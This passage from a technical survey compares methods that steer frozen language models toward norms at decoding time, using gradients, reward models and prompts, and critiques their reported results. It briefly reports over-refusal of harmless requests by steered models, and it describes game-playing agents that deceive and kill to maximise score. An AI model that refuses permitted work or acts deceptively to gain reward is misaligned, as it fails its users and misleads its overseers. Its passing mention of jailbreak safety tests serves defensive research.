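| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 55.8 |

∇-Reasoner beats best-of-8 in every row, but some of the margins are tiny. On MATH-500 with Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 71.0% against 70.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500 in a single run. The leads of 2.6 and 3.6 points with the two Instruct models are more convincing. Majority voting did better than ∇-Reasoner on AIME 2025 with both Qwen models, although Wang and colleagues say their method outperforms all other generation-time methods. They also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 35,000 problems, which brought it to 70.8% on MATH-500, about the same as ∇-Reasoner achieved with frozen weights.

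The share of proposals that fail to improve the reward is stronger evidence that the gradient helps. With best-of-8, about 66% of draws failed, as the theory predicts. With ∇-Reasoner, 32.8% failed for Qwen-2.5, 28.9% for its Instruct version and 40.1% for Llama. However, best-of-8 writes each reply from scratch, while ∇-Reasoner's proposals keep the opening of a draft that may already have scored higher than several others. Some of the difference could come from keeping that opening. Resampling the same positions from unoptimised logits would show how much.

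The optimiser settings are another reason to make that comparison. The learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over the 20 steps, and this type of optimiser usually moves each number by about the learning rate at each step, so a logit would move by only about 0.1 in total. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, that could turn an even choice between two tokens into roughly 61 to 39. If the published settings are accurate, the gradient can change the choice between tokens with similar probabilities, but it can't make a token likely when the frozen model gives it a low probability.

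How efficient the method appears depends on how computation is measured. Wang and colleagues count model calls, and ∇-Reasoner made up to 40.2% fewer than the baselines. But a single call can generate one token or process a whole reply in parallel, which takes far more arithmetic. In a simulated run on 83 AMC problems with ideal batching, ∇-Reasoner took 152.1 seconds and best-of-8 took 136.1. ∇-Reasoner performed about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8, enough to run roughly best-of-200. It took only slightly longer because graphics processors handle parallel passes much more efficiently than token-by-token generation.

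### Discrete auto-regressive biasing

GGRO's way of choosing tokens comes from a method that also uses gradients but never optimises continuous logits. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, paired each response with a second sequence of "bias tokens", which guide the response but never appear in it. The frozen model writes a response, and a backward pass through the scorer gives a slope G(v) for every token v at every position. The program then samples a bias token at each position with probability proportional to

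exp( G(v) · (1 − ŷ(v)) / τ )

Here ŷ(v) is 1 for the token already in the response and 0 for every other token, and τ is a temperature. The slope is the same g · E(v) as in the section on soft embeddings. The candidates are limited to the 250 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen model at that position.

The frozen model then regenerates the response from left to right. At each position, the program lowers every token's logit in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding and the bias token's embedding. Words close in meaning to the bias token receive only a small penalty, so the model can choose one that fits the sentence. The program repeats this cycle, typically 20 times, and returns the best-scoring response.

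The scorers were small classifiers for positive sentiment and toxic language, plus a formula for including keywords. A toxicity classifier is closer to a single norm than a general reward model, but its norm is fixed in training. In the sentiment test, a separate classifier gave the method's texts an average probability of 0.975 of being positive, compared with 0.670 for COLD's, and the texts were also more fluent by a standard measure. The method generated 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, an earlier method that optimises continuous biases and must pass gradients back through the whole generation process. The sentiment and toxicity texts were at most 50 tokens long.

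Pynadath and Zhang scored sentiment as the logit for the desired class minus the logit for the undesired class. They found that this gave more effective gradients than the log-probability, although the same change didn't help BOLT. Their result is some experimental support for the margin s defined earlier for a yes-or-no judge.

### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Pynadath and Zhang's method can change any position, but changing a few tokens may be enough. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They looked for positions where the instruction-trained model's top token was not among the base model's top three. They found that the base model gave its own top token a probability below 0.5 at more than 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

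Fei and colleagues then let a small trained language model supply a word wherever the large base model was uncertain. This method uses no gradients. With help from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 57.9% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for the large model's own chat version. They use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions.

Their finding doesn't show that a chat model is uncertain wherever it breaks a norm. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.99, a program that intervenes only when the model is uncertain will let the claim through, as would ∇-Reasoner's rule for skipping confident tokens. An earlier intervention might still steer the text away from the claim.

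### How GGRO works

Lin and Zhang combined the two ideas in GGRO, which they presented at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The frozen model writes its most likely token at each position until the entropy of its next prediction exceeds a threshold, which ends the segment. The program then uses a backward pass through the reward model to pick a "nudging token" for the start of the segment, and the frozen model rewrites the segment from that token. The program repeats this to produce up to eight versions, keeps the one with the highest reward, and starts the next segment.

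At the start of the segment, the program picks the token v with the highest value of

p(v) ∝ exp( ∂R/∂y(v) · (1 − ŷ(v)) )

where R is the reward. Lin and Zhang print this formula with a minus sign before the gradient, which would select the token expected to lower the reward most. Their own appendix derives a rule that moves towards higher values of the function being optimised. The slip seems to come from defining that function as −R, although in Pynadath and Zhang's formula higher values are better. In Lin and Zhang's experiments, segments chosen with the gradient had higher rewards than segments sampled without it, so the minus sign is probably just a misprint.

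The factor (1 − ŷ(v)) causes a separate problem. Suppose the current token has a slope of 5 and the best alternative has a slope of 2. To first order, swapping them would lower the reward by 3. But the formula gives the current token an exponent of 0 and the alternative an exponent of 2, so the alternative gets the higher weight. The original derivation subtracts the current token's slope, but Pynadath and Zhang's simplification drops that term. GGRO can recover from a bad nudge because it compares the finished segments by reward.

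The method has no fluency term, so it relies on the frozen model's own writing between adjustments, and on a limit of 25 candidate tokens, to keep the text fluent. Lin and Zhang describe these as the 25 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, but that limit could never change which token ranks first. They say they follow Pynadath and Zhang, who take the tokens with the highest probability under the frozen model, which would protect fluency.

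GGRO, unlike ∇-Reasoner, scores unfinished replies. Lin and Zhang cite earlier work showing that rewards for segments cut at high-entropy points correlate strongly with the reward for the complete reply. This correlation may not hold for a norm against misleading by omission, since the missing fact could appear in the next segment.

### GGRO's results

The safety test is the same forced-opening attack as before. The table also includes harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

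| Test | 8B: unsteered | 8B: best-of-64 | 8B: GGRO | 3B: unsteered | 3B: best-of-64 | 3B: GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Helpfulness (1 to 10) | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
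| MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

GGRO's clearest gain is on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered the attack success rate from 25.0% to 11.0%, compared with 14.0% for best-of-64, though the test used only 100 requests. On the 3B model, GGRO barely beats CARDS, which accepts or rejects segments by reward without using gradients and allowed 60.5% of attacks to succeed.

The other gains over best-of-64 are small. In direct comparisons of helpfulness on the 8B model, the judge preferred GGRO's reply 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's 44.7%. On ARC-Challenge, the difference is one or two questions out of 100.

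GGRO refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 but fewer than the unsteered 8B model. Many of the extra refusals involved private details of fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address. The test counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a list of common refusal phrases, so it could miss evasive answers.

To measure the gradient's contribution, Lin and Zhang replaced the nudged segments with segments sampled from the frozen model, and still kept the one with the highest reward. Attack success rose from 26.0% to 38.0%. The full method had lowered attack success by 28 points compared with the unsteered model, so about 16 of those points came from choosing among segments and 12 from the nudging tokens. The nudging tokens added 2 points on ARC-Challenge and about 1 on MMLU-Pro.

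Even the 12 points may not all depend on the gradient's direction. Any unexpected token might interrupt a harmful reply and give the model another chance to refuse, and the ablation includes no control run with random nudging tokens. Such a control matters because a related method, *GradCuit* (2026), which optimises internal states of a frozen model for reasoning problems, remained competitive with the earlier LatentSeek even when random directions replaced the reward gradients.

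The entropy threshold also has a large effect. Lin and Zhang varied it on 100 of the harmful requests.

| Entropy threshold | Successful attacks | Nudging tokens as a share of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 16.2% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 13.8% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 9.7% |
| 1.75 | 30% | 8.5% |
| 2.0 | 38% | 6.3% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 3.1% |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.5 corresponds to an even choice among about 4.5 tokens, and 2.0 to an even choice among about 7.4. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 increased attack success by 12 points, so interventions at moderately uncertain positions matter a lot in this test. Measuring uncertainty by the top token's probability, as Fei and colleagues did, gave an attack success rate of 32.0% instead of 26.0%.

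GGRO was slower than best-of-64 on short replies but much faster on longer ones. For 100 short replies to ordinary prompts, GGRO took 252 minutes and best-of-64 took 201. For 100 longer answers, GGRO took 274 minutes compared with 1,092 on ARC-Challenge, and 367 compared with 1,293 on MMLU-Pro. Lin and Zhang used a threshold of 2.0 for the longer answers, which meant fewer interruptions, but at that threshold GGRO had no advantage over sampling segments without gradients in the safety test.

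## Weighing several norms against each other

SEA, ∇-Reasoner and GGRO each follow one scorer in their main tests, but an operator may care about several norms at once. The steered distribution extends to two norms if each has its own score and its own strength in the exponent:

p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(λ₁·s₁ + λ₂·s₂)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a gradient method moves the logits along

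∇log p + λ₁·∇s₁ + λ₂·∇s₂

Suppose a reader sends in a short story with stilted dialogue and asks for an opinion. The reply begins "The dialogue is", and the frozen model gives "wooden" and "lively" a probability of 0.5 each. A scorer for "do not deceive the reader" gives "wooden" 2 and "lively" 0. A scorer for "do not discourage the reader" gives "wooden" 0 and "lively" 1. As the logit of "wooden" rises, the average honesty score changes with slope +0.5 and the average encouragement score with slope −0.25. With weight λ₁ on honesty and λ₂ on encouragement, the combined slope is 0.5·λ₁ − 0.25·λ₂, which is zero when λ₂ is twice λ₁.

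| λ₁ (honesty) | λ₂ (encouragement) | Ratio λ₂/λ₁ | "wooden" | "lively" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

If the frozen model gives two words equal probability, the ratio of the weights determines which word becomes more probable, and the size of the weights determines by how much. If the model already gives one word a higher probability, the size of the weights can also affect which word ends up more probable. For example, when "lively" starts with a probability of 0.9, equal weights of 1 give "wooden" a probability of 0.23, while equal weights of 3 raise it to 0.69.

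A third word may satisfy both norms fairly well. If "unpolished" scores 1.6 for honesty and 0.8 for encouragement, it has the highest weighted score whenever the ratio is between 0.5 and 8. If it scored only 0.8 and 0.4, at least one of the other two words would have a higher weighted score at every ratio.

### Two reward models in SEA

COLD added up several handwritten requirements in this way, and Yuan and colleagues tried the same in SEA with two learned scorers. They used general reward models, choosing one for its high rank on conversation in a standard benchmark and the other for its high rank on safety. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 compared each reply with the one people had preferred in the dataset.

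| Scorer used by SEA | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 82.00% | 71.43% |
| Harmlessness only | 79.00% | 75.00% |
| Both | 80.00% | 78.00% |

Compared with the first scorer alone, using both scorers lowered helpfulness by two points and raised harmlessness by more than six. Oddly, using both also produced higher harmlessness than using the harmlessness scorer alone. The two reward models may offset each other's errors, but chance could also explain the result. Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, and with 100 of them the standard error would be about four points. The test also doesn't show how SEA would handle two norms that strongly conflict, because two general reward models probably agree about most replies.

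### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

In the story example, equal weights favour honesty only because the honesty scorer happens to separate the two words by 2 points and the other scorer by 1. More generally, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that when candidates are ranked by a weighted sum, a scorer's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. Doubling all of a scorer's scores therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight.

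In their system, a small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of a reply, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system uses no gradients. Each scorer is a version of the frozen model with a small trained add-on, so the objectives are fixed in training and the scorers don't take a written norm as input. The typical standard deviation of the scores was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, the harmlessness scorer would have 52.2% of the influence, the helpfulness scorer 39.0% and the honesty scorer 8.9%.

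The remedy is to subtract each scorer's average over the seven candidates and divide by its standard deviation. When Karmakar and colleagues removed this step, the judged honesty of the replies fell from 0.660 to 0.414 and their quality from 0.792 to 0.596, while safety hardly changed. Most of the damage probably occurred because the scores, without rescaling, were tiny compared with the other terms that decide which candidate wins, an effect they also report. They took the results as confirmation that the other scorers had outweighed the honesty scorer. But the combined measure of quality, safety and honesty also fell by about 0.2 in the three of their seven weight settings where a single scorer has all the weight and no other scorer could outweigh it. The rule about influence follows from arithmetic, so it holds regardless of this experiment.

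Rescaling makes the weights comparable, but giving a norm more weight still doesn't guarantee a higher score on it. Replies scored 0.649 for honesty when all the weight was on honesty, and 0.694 when the weight was split between helpfulness and harmlessness. Across the settings, the correlation between a norm's weight and the score on that norm was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few settings.

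If all seven candidates are equally honest, rescaling within such a small batch divides by a very small standard deviation and turns meaningless differences into large ones. Measuring each scorer's spread once, over many prompts, would be safer. In a gradient method, the length of each scorer's gradient also matters, because a scorer with a larger gradient moves the logits further at the same weight.

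### Setting minimum levels instead of weights

An operator may find it easier to say how honest the replies should be than to say what honesty is worth in units of encouragement. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP* (short for Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette), let the user set a minimum average level cᵢ for each value. The program then looks for the distribution q closest to the frozen model's that meets them all:

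minimise KL(q‖p), subject to average sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i

The solution has the same form as before, but now the weights are the output of a calculation. They are the non-negative values that maximise

Σ λᵢ·cᵢ − log Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the average of exp(Σ λᵢ·sᵢ) over the frozen model's replies. The slope of this expression for each weight is the target minus the current average, so the program raises the weight of any value that falls short and lowers the weight of any value that exceeds its target. The function has a single peak, and the program needs only a stored sample of scored replies, 2,000 in the experiments, to find it.

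In the two-word example, let q be the probability of "wooden". The average honesty is 2q and the average encouragement is 1 − q. Minimum levels of 1.2 for honesty and 0.3 for encouragement require q to be between 0.6 and 0.7. The closest permitted value to the original 0.5 is 0.6, which gives λ₁ = 0.20 and λ₂ = 0, because encouragement is already above its minimum. Raising the minimum for encouragement to 0.5 would require q to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, so no weights can achieve both levels, although each is achievable alone. In MAP, the calculation then fails to converge, so the user can tell that the targets are incompatible for this model.

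The main experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small and fairly old language model. The scorers were a humour classifier and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, none of which takes a written norm as input. The user set each target as a percentile of the scores of the unsteered model's replies. Further constraints on diversity, coherence and fluency needed weights close to zero when the program targeted all three values.

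| Target | Weights: humour, helpfulness, harmlessness | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 |
| All three at 50th percentile | 2.53, 0.23, 0.28 | 2.44 | −1.38 | 0.21 |
| All three at 60th percentile | 6.30, 0.83, 0.93 | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 |
| All three at 70th percentile | 12.77, 1.53, 1.69 | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness only, 80th | 0.72 for helpfulness | 1.99 | −0.75 | −0.35 |
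| Harmlessness only, 80th | 1.27 for harmlessness | 1.97 | −1.86 | 0.97 |

Reaching equal percentiles required a weight for humour between 7 and 11 times as large as the others, which few people would have guessed. The last two rows show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, as raising either alone lowered the other. OPT-1.3B could not reach the 80th percentile for all three values at once, but Llama2-7B-chat could, so the limit depends on the frozen model as well as on the values.

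The calculation is less reliable in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues drew random targets above the original model's levels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the feasible ones. If the calculation were exact, every resulting set of weights would improve both values. Only 55% did, compared with 21% of randomly chosen weights.

One likely reason is that the program applies the soft version of best-of-N to 16 replies from the frozen model instead of sampling from the full steered distribution. Another is that Z(λ) pools the replies to all prompts, whereas the problem as stated calls for a separate Z for each prompt. Pooling counts a shift towards easier prompts as progress, even though a chatbot can't choose its prompts. A gradient method could use the same weights, but its approximations would add further error.

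The minimum also applies to the average across replies, so a chatbot can meet a target for honesty with many very honest replies and a few deceptive ones. A norm that must hold every time needs a check on each reply as well.

### Separating the question from the preference

Even with a single norm, a program has to weigh the norm against answering the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, treat these as two rewards and derive a score that needs no separate scorer. The frozen model reads the reply twice, once with the preference in its prompt and once without. If n is the preference, the basic score is

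(1 − λ) · log p(y|x) + λ · log p(y|x,n)

which can be rearranged as

log p(y|x) + λ · [ log p(y|x,n) − log p(y|x) ]

This score has the same form as the steering objective. The first term is the reply's log-probability given the question alone, and the bracket measures how much more likely the reply becomes when the preference is added to the prompt. At λ = 1, the score is the reply's log-probability under the full prompt. Larger values of λ give the preference more weight than the model would by itself.

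Suppose reply A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −38 with it, while reply B has −35 without it and −36 with it. At λ = 1, B scores higher, at −36 to A's −38. At λ = 20, the setting that Zhang and colleagues recommend, A scores 0 and B scores −55. The ranking changes at λ = 1.67.

REAR ranks whole replies, or partial replies during a tree search, without computing gradients. Its preferences are written in plain language, so it is closer to a written norm than a reward model is, but most of them concern taste. One user, for example, wants to enjoy studying mathematics but dislikes gamified learning. On a test of following such preferences, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.0 with greedy decoding, 74.1 when the REAR score was used to choose among 16 replies, and 77.7 with tree search. When the same model judged its own 16 replies in words, it scored only 69.0.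 Performance rose and then fell as λ increased, though values from 3 to 50 gave similar results.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, use the same difference of log-probabilities for several written preferences at once, and change the weights as the text grows. After each token, the program adds up the score Rₖ that each preference has earned so far and sets

wₖ ∝ (user's weight)ₖ · exp(−Rₖ/τ)

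where τ controls how far the weights can move. With equal starting weights, τ = 1 and running scores of 3 and 1, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, so the neglected preference gets most of the attention. On tests with four preferences per question, this raised the average score of the worst-served preference from 2.00 to 2.25 out of 5 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with listing the preferences in the prompt. In a separate test on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the changing weights lowered that score only from 1.87 to 1.80, so most of the benefit seems to come from other parts of the method.

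A weakness of the running score, when applied to moral norms, is that it measures how much the preference changes the text's probability rather than how well the text complies. If the frozen model would be honest anyway, that change stays near zero, and the program may treat honesty as neglected.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues, instead combines the next-token probabilities of several models, each tuned for one objective, using weights the user chooses. If each model has the ideal form p · exp(λ·sₖ) and the weights add up to one, raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives p · exp(λ · Σ wₖ·sₖ). This is exact for whole replies but only approximate token by token. The method also needs a tuned model for every objective. *PARM* (2025) argues that scorers trained separately can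 steer the text away from the trade-off the user asked for, and replaces them with one scorer that takes the user's preferences into account.

### Ethics against reward in an agent's choices

The clearest measurements of how much performance an agent loses by following a norm come from games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested agents on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games in which the player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. Human-made labels record whether each action involves deception, killing, stealing and so on. The agents had learned to maximize their score without regard to ethics.

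The method reweights actions, not tokens, and uses no gradients. A separate classifier for each kind of misconduct reads the scene and each available action. Softmax turns its logits into probabilities that favour the cleaner actions, and the program mixes these with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Mixing probabilities suppresses an action the classifier disfavours less than adding scores in an exponent does. If the agent gives a killing a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.01, an equal mixture puts it at 0.46, while multiplying the two with equal weights, as the exponential form does, puts it at 0.23.

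The table covers ten test games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are scaled so that a random player scores 100. Each steered agent was steered against one kind of misconduct. The deception column shows results for agents steered against deception, while the other columns average over all the targets.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
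| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Trained with an ethical penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |

Steering at α = 0.5 reduced deception by almost half, but it also reduced the agent's points by almost half. At α = 1 the classifier alone determines every action, and the agent plays no better than a random one. Training with an ethical penalty removed nearly as many violations overall while keeping most of the points, so steering does better only on the misconduct it targets. Steering does let an operator change the target without retraining, and it works in either direction. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the preference, the ethically trained agents behaved worse.

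Steering against killing also tended to reduce physical harm and stealing, but deception and spying often increased. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that this is because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. An agent steered against only one of these may therefore do more of the other. The operator has to decide which is worse, but the published method gives every targeted norm the same weight.

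## Other ways to steer a frozen model towards a norm

Gradient steering needs a scorer with open weights, and usually one that shares the frozen model's vocabulary. Several other methods also keep the model's weights fixed but require less, and the simplest needs only a sentence in the prompt. Researchers have seldom tested these methods against SEA, ∇-Reasoner or GGRO, but many of the experiments include best-of-N, which allows an indirect comparison.

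### Putting the norm in the prompt

Abbo and Belpaeme prompted a 13-billion-parameter chat model, built without the usual moral guardrails, to continue 1,000 short dialogues. One prompt asked for a short response, and another asked for one that aligned with a named Schwartz value. Averaged over the ten values, their classifier detected the value in 55% of the continuations with the plain prompt and in 82% when the prompt named the value. Self-direction rose from 37% to 84%, but conformity only from 41% to 51%. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that conformity is more abstract and depends more on the social setting.

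The rise probably overstates the real change. The prompt contains the name of the value, so a reply can repeat it, and the test doesn't distinguish naming a value from acting on it.

A prompt works through any text interface and adds almost no computation, but it has no strength setting. It also does little for a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions. In *Constructing Your Model's Value Distinction* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), adding a safety prompt to the base version of LLaMA2-7B raised its win rate in a test of helpfulness and harmlessness from 16% to 16.5%. SEA had its largest effect on models without preference training, so gradients may be most useful for the models that prompting improves least.

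The operator also has to know which norm applies. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen, to identify the relevant cultural norms. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 610 norms from 124 countries and regions into short scenes in which a person follows the norm, a person breaks it, or nobody has acted yet. The Qwen model learned to state the norm behind each scene. When a user asks a question, it writes the relevant norms, and a frozen model answers with those norms in its prompt. For example, when a user asks for sunscreen advice, the frozen model also suggests suitable clothing.

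On 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, a trained norm-writing model raised the share of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model's replies that included at least one expected norm from 52.4% to 76.8%. Training contributed little of this gain, because the same norm-writing model scored 72.7% before training. In a human check of 50 questions, an untrained norm writer with three examples in its prompt scored slightly higher than the trained one, at 75% compared with 73%. On a second benchmark, CultureBank, the share barely changed, from 81.3% to 81.6%.

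The measure counts claims in the reply that match a norm. This is reasonable for advice about local customs, since the user wants to hear about the custom, but the measure doesn't show whether a reply complies with a norm about how to reply. An agreement scorer could check that, using the generated norms as its input n.

### Amplifying the effect of the norm

When a model follows a norm only partly, a program can measure how the norm changes each prediction and exaggerate the change. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* calls its version OPAD. At every position, the frozen model predicts the next token twice, once with the norm n in its prompt and once without. The program then samples from

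p′(v) ∝ p(v|n) · ( p(v|n) / p(v) )^(1/β)

where p(v|n) is the probability of token v with the norm and p(v) is its probability without. A smaller β means stronger steering. The printed formula also includes the ratio for the previous token, but that token is already fixed, so the extra factor is the same for every candidate and cancels.

In logarithms, the formula is log p(v) plus (1 + 1/β) times the difference that the norm makes. REAR uses the same score to rank whole replies, while here it applies to single tokens.

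Suppose the frozen model gives "wooden" and "lively" a probability of 0.5 each, and an honesty norm in the prompt changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.69 and 0.31, and at β = 0.5 it gives 0.77 and 0.23. Suppose also that the norm raises the probability of an odd third token from 0.0001 to 0.001. Because this is a tenfold increase, at β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the token's probability by another hundred, and the model would then generate it about 8% of the time.

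The experiments show a similar limit. GPT-4 Turbo compared replies to 400 prompts that asked the model to write in the style of a particular field, such as academic research.

| β | OPAD preferred | OPAD rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1.0 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

REAR worked well at much higher settings, probably because it only chooses among replies that the model has already written fluently.

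On the HH-RLHF prompts, where the principles describe helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge preferred OPAD to putting the principle in the prompt by 35.8% to 23.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. OPAD's advantage over prompting was smaller, at 19.5% to 16.5%, for a Llama 3.1 model that already followed instructions well. Against best-of-16, OPAD lost by 25.3% to 36.3% with Vicuna and won by 30.0% to 26.3% with Mistral. Best-of-16 was a strong baseline because its scorer was a reward model trained on preferences from the same collection as the prompts.

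OPAD roughly doubles the time per token, because the model makes two predictions, but it needs no scorer and no backward pass. It is one of the few methods whose published tests use written principles, though many of those principles concern style. Its main weakness is that it depends on how the frozen model responds to the norm. If an honesty norm mostly makes the model talk about honesty, OPAD will make it do so even more, whereas a well-trained separate scorer could penalise lies. OPAD also evaluates each token only by the norm's immediate effect on it, while SEA and ∇-Reasoner score a complete draft.

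An earlier method treats the same comparison as an estimate of a gradient. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, wanted to move the model's predictions in the direction that most increases how well the reply satisfies a preference. Computing this direction normally requires a scorer. They estimated it from the change in the predictions when the preference is added to the prompt, then took a single step. In its simplest case, the formula is

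new prediction = original prediction + r · g / ‖g‖

where g is the estimated gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, and r is the largest step that a limit on divergence allows. Dividing by the length keeps only the direction of g. A norm that barely affects a particular word therefore moves the prediction as far as one that affects it strongly, whereas OPAD's adjustment shrinks when the norm makes little difference.

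The estimate also relies on a linear approximation, so the OPAD paper argues that it works best when the principle changes the predictions only slightly. The methods performed similarly on HH-RLHF. With Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 30.8% of comparisons and lost 29.7%, and with Mistral it won as often as it lost. In a later test with a different judge, OPAD with Vicuna-13B won 33.5% and lost 36.0%. Its lead was clearer in summarisation, where it won 37.3% and lost 28.0% with Vicuna-7B.

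### Predicting the final score

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, reweighted candidate tokens with a value function, a network that predicts the final score from a partial reply:

p′(v) ∝ p(v) · exp( λ · V(text so far + v) )

V is a network that learns to predict a reward model's scores from partial text. Its training data are many replies that the frozen model wrote and the reward model scored. Running V on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so the program runs it on only the most likely candidates (20 in the summarisation tests) and gives all other tokens the candidates' average value.

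Han and colleagues' formula only approximates the solution to the steering objective, although they present it as exact. Other methods that rely on a predicted average score are also approximate.

Value augmented sampling still worked well. In dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of best-of-128 54.25% of the time. In summarisation the two methods were about even, but value augmented sampling used less than a sixth of the computation. The scorers were reward models, including one for whether all of a summary's claims come from the source article, a criterion that is close to a norm of honesty but is fixed in training.

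The value function learns from the frozen model's ordinary replies, which include little of the text that strong steering produces. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, 2026) addressed this by training in rounds. They sampled four replies per prompt, trained the value function on the replies' scores, used it to steer the model towards better replies, and trained it again on those. Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds.

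GPT-4 preferred the steered replies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to its unsteered ones 77.52% of the time, compared with 68.49% for value augmented sampling and 72.45% for DPO, a common form of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues estimate that training took eight times as much computation as value augmented sampling and half as much as DPO. A value function trained on replies from a 3-billion-parameter model also raised the rewards of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the operator may not have to train a new one for every model.

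They also tested safety with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, using the value function to rank chunks of text instead of reweighting tokens. The share of safe replies rose from 65.27% to 86.17% for a Llama model without safety training, and from 92.87% to 97.48% for one with it. The reported test set has 200 prompts, but these percentages don't match whole numbers of replies out of 200, so the true sample size is unclear.

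Value functions can be trained with some scorers that gradient methods can't use, because training V requires only the scorer's final number. The scorer could be a closed model or a judge that writes out its reasoning, such as RewardAnything. The frozen model needs to supply only its next-token probabilities. However, a value function trained for one norm predicts agreement with that norm alone, so changing the norm requires new training unless V also reads the norm as input. A gradient method with a scorer that reads written norms could switch norms immediately.

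The strength λ is usually the same at every token. *TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small router to set λ at each token, using a reward model that checks steps in mathematical reasoning. This improved reasoning performance by up to 8.4% over existing token-level methods, which is evidence for varying λ, although the reward model measures logical consistency, not agreement with a norm.

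### Changing the hidden state

Just before it computes its logits, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. A fixed matrix W then gives the logits:

z = W·h + b

Adding a vector u to the hidden state adds W·u to the logits. The hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so a program can't freely raise one token's logit without changing others. Tokens with similar rows in W tend to have logits that rise and fall together.

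#### RE-Control

RE-Control chooses u by following a gradient. As *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes it, a small three-layer network reads the hidden state and predicts the final reward. At each token, the program repeatedly moves u in the direction that raises the prediction:

u ← u + η · ∇V(h + u)

The method needs no soft embeddings because the hidden state is already continuous. The backward pass runs through a tiny value network instead of a full reward model, and the reward model that supplies the training scores can have any vocabulary. However, the operator must train the value network on hidden states from the model being steered. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), the original work used 349,000 prompts for this.

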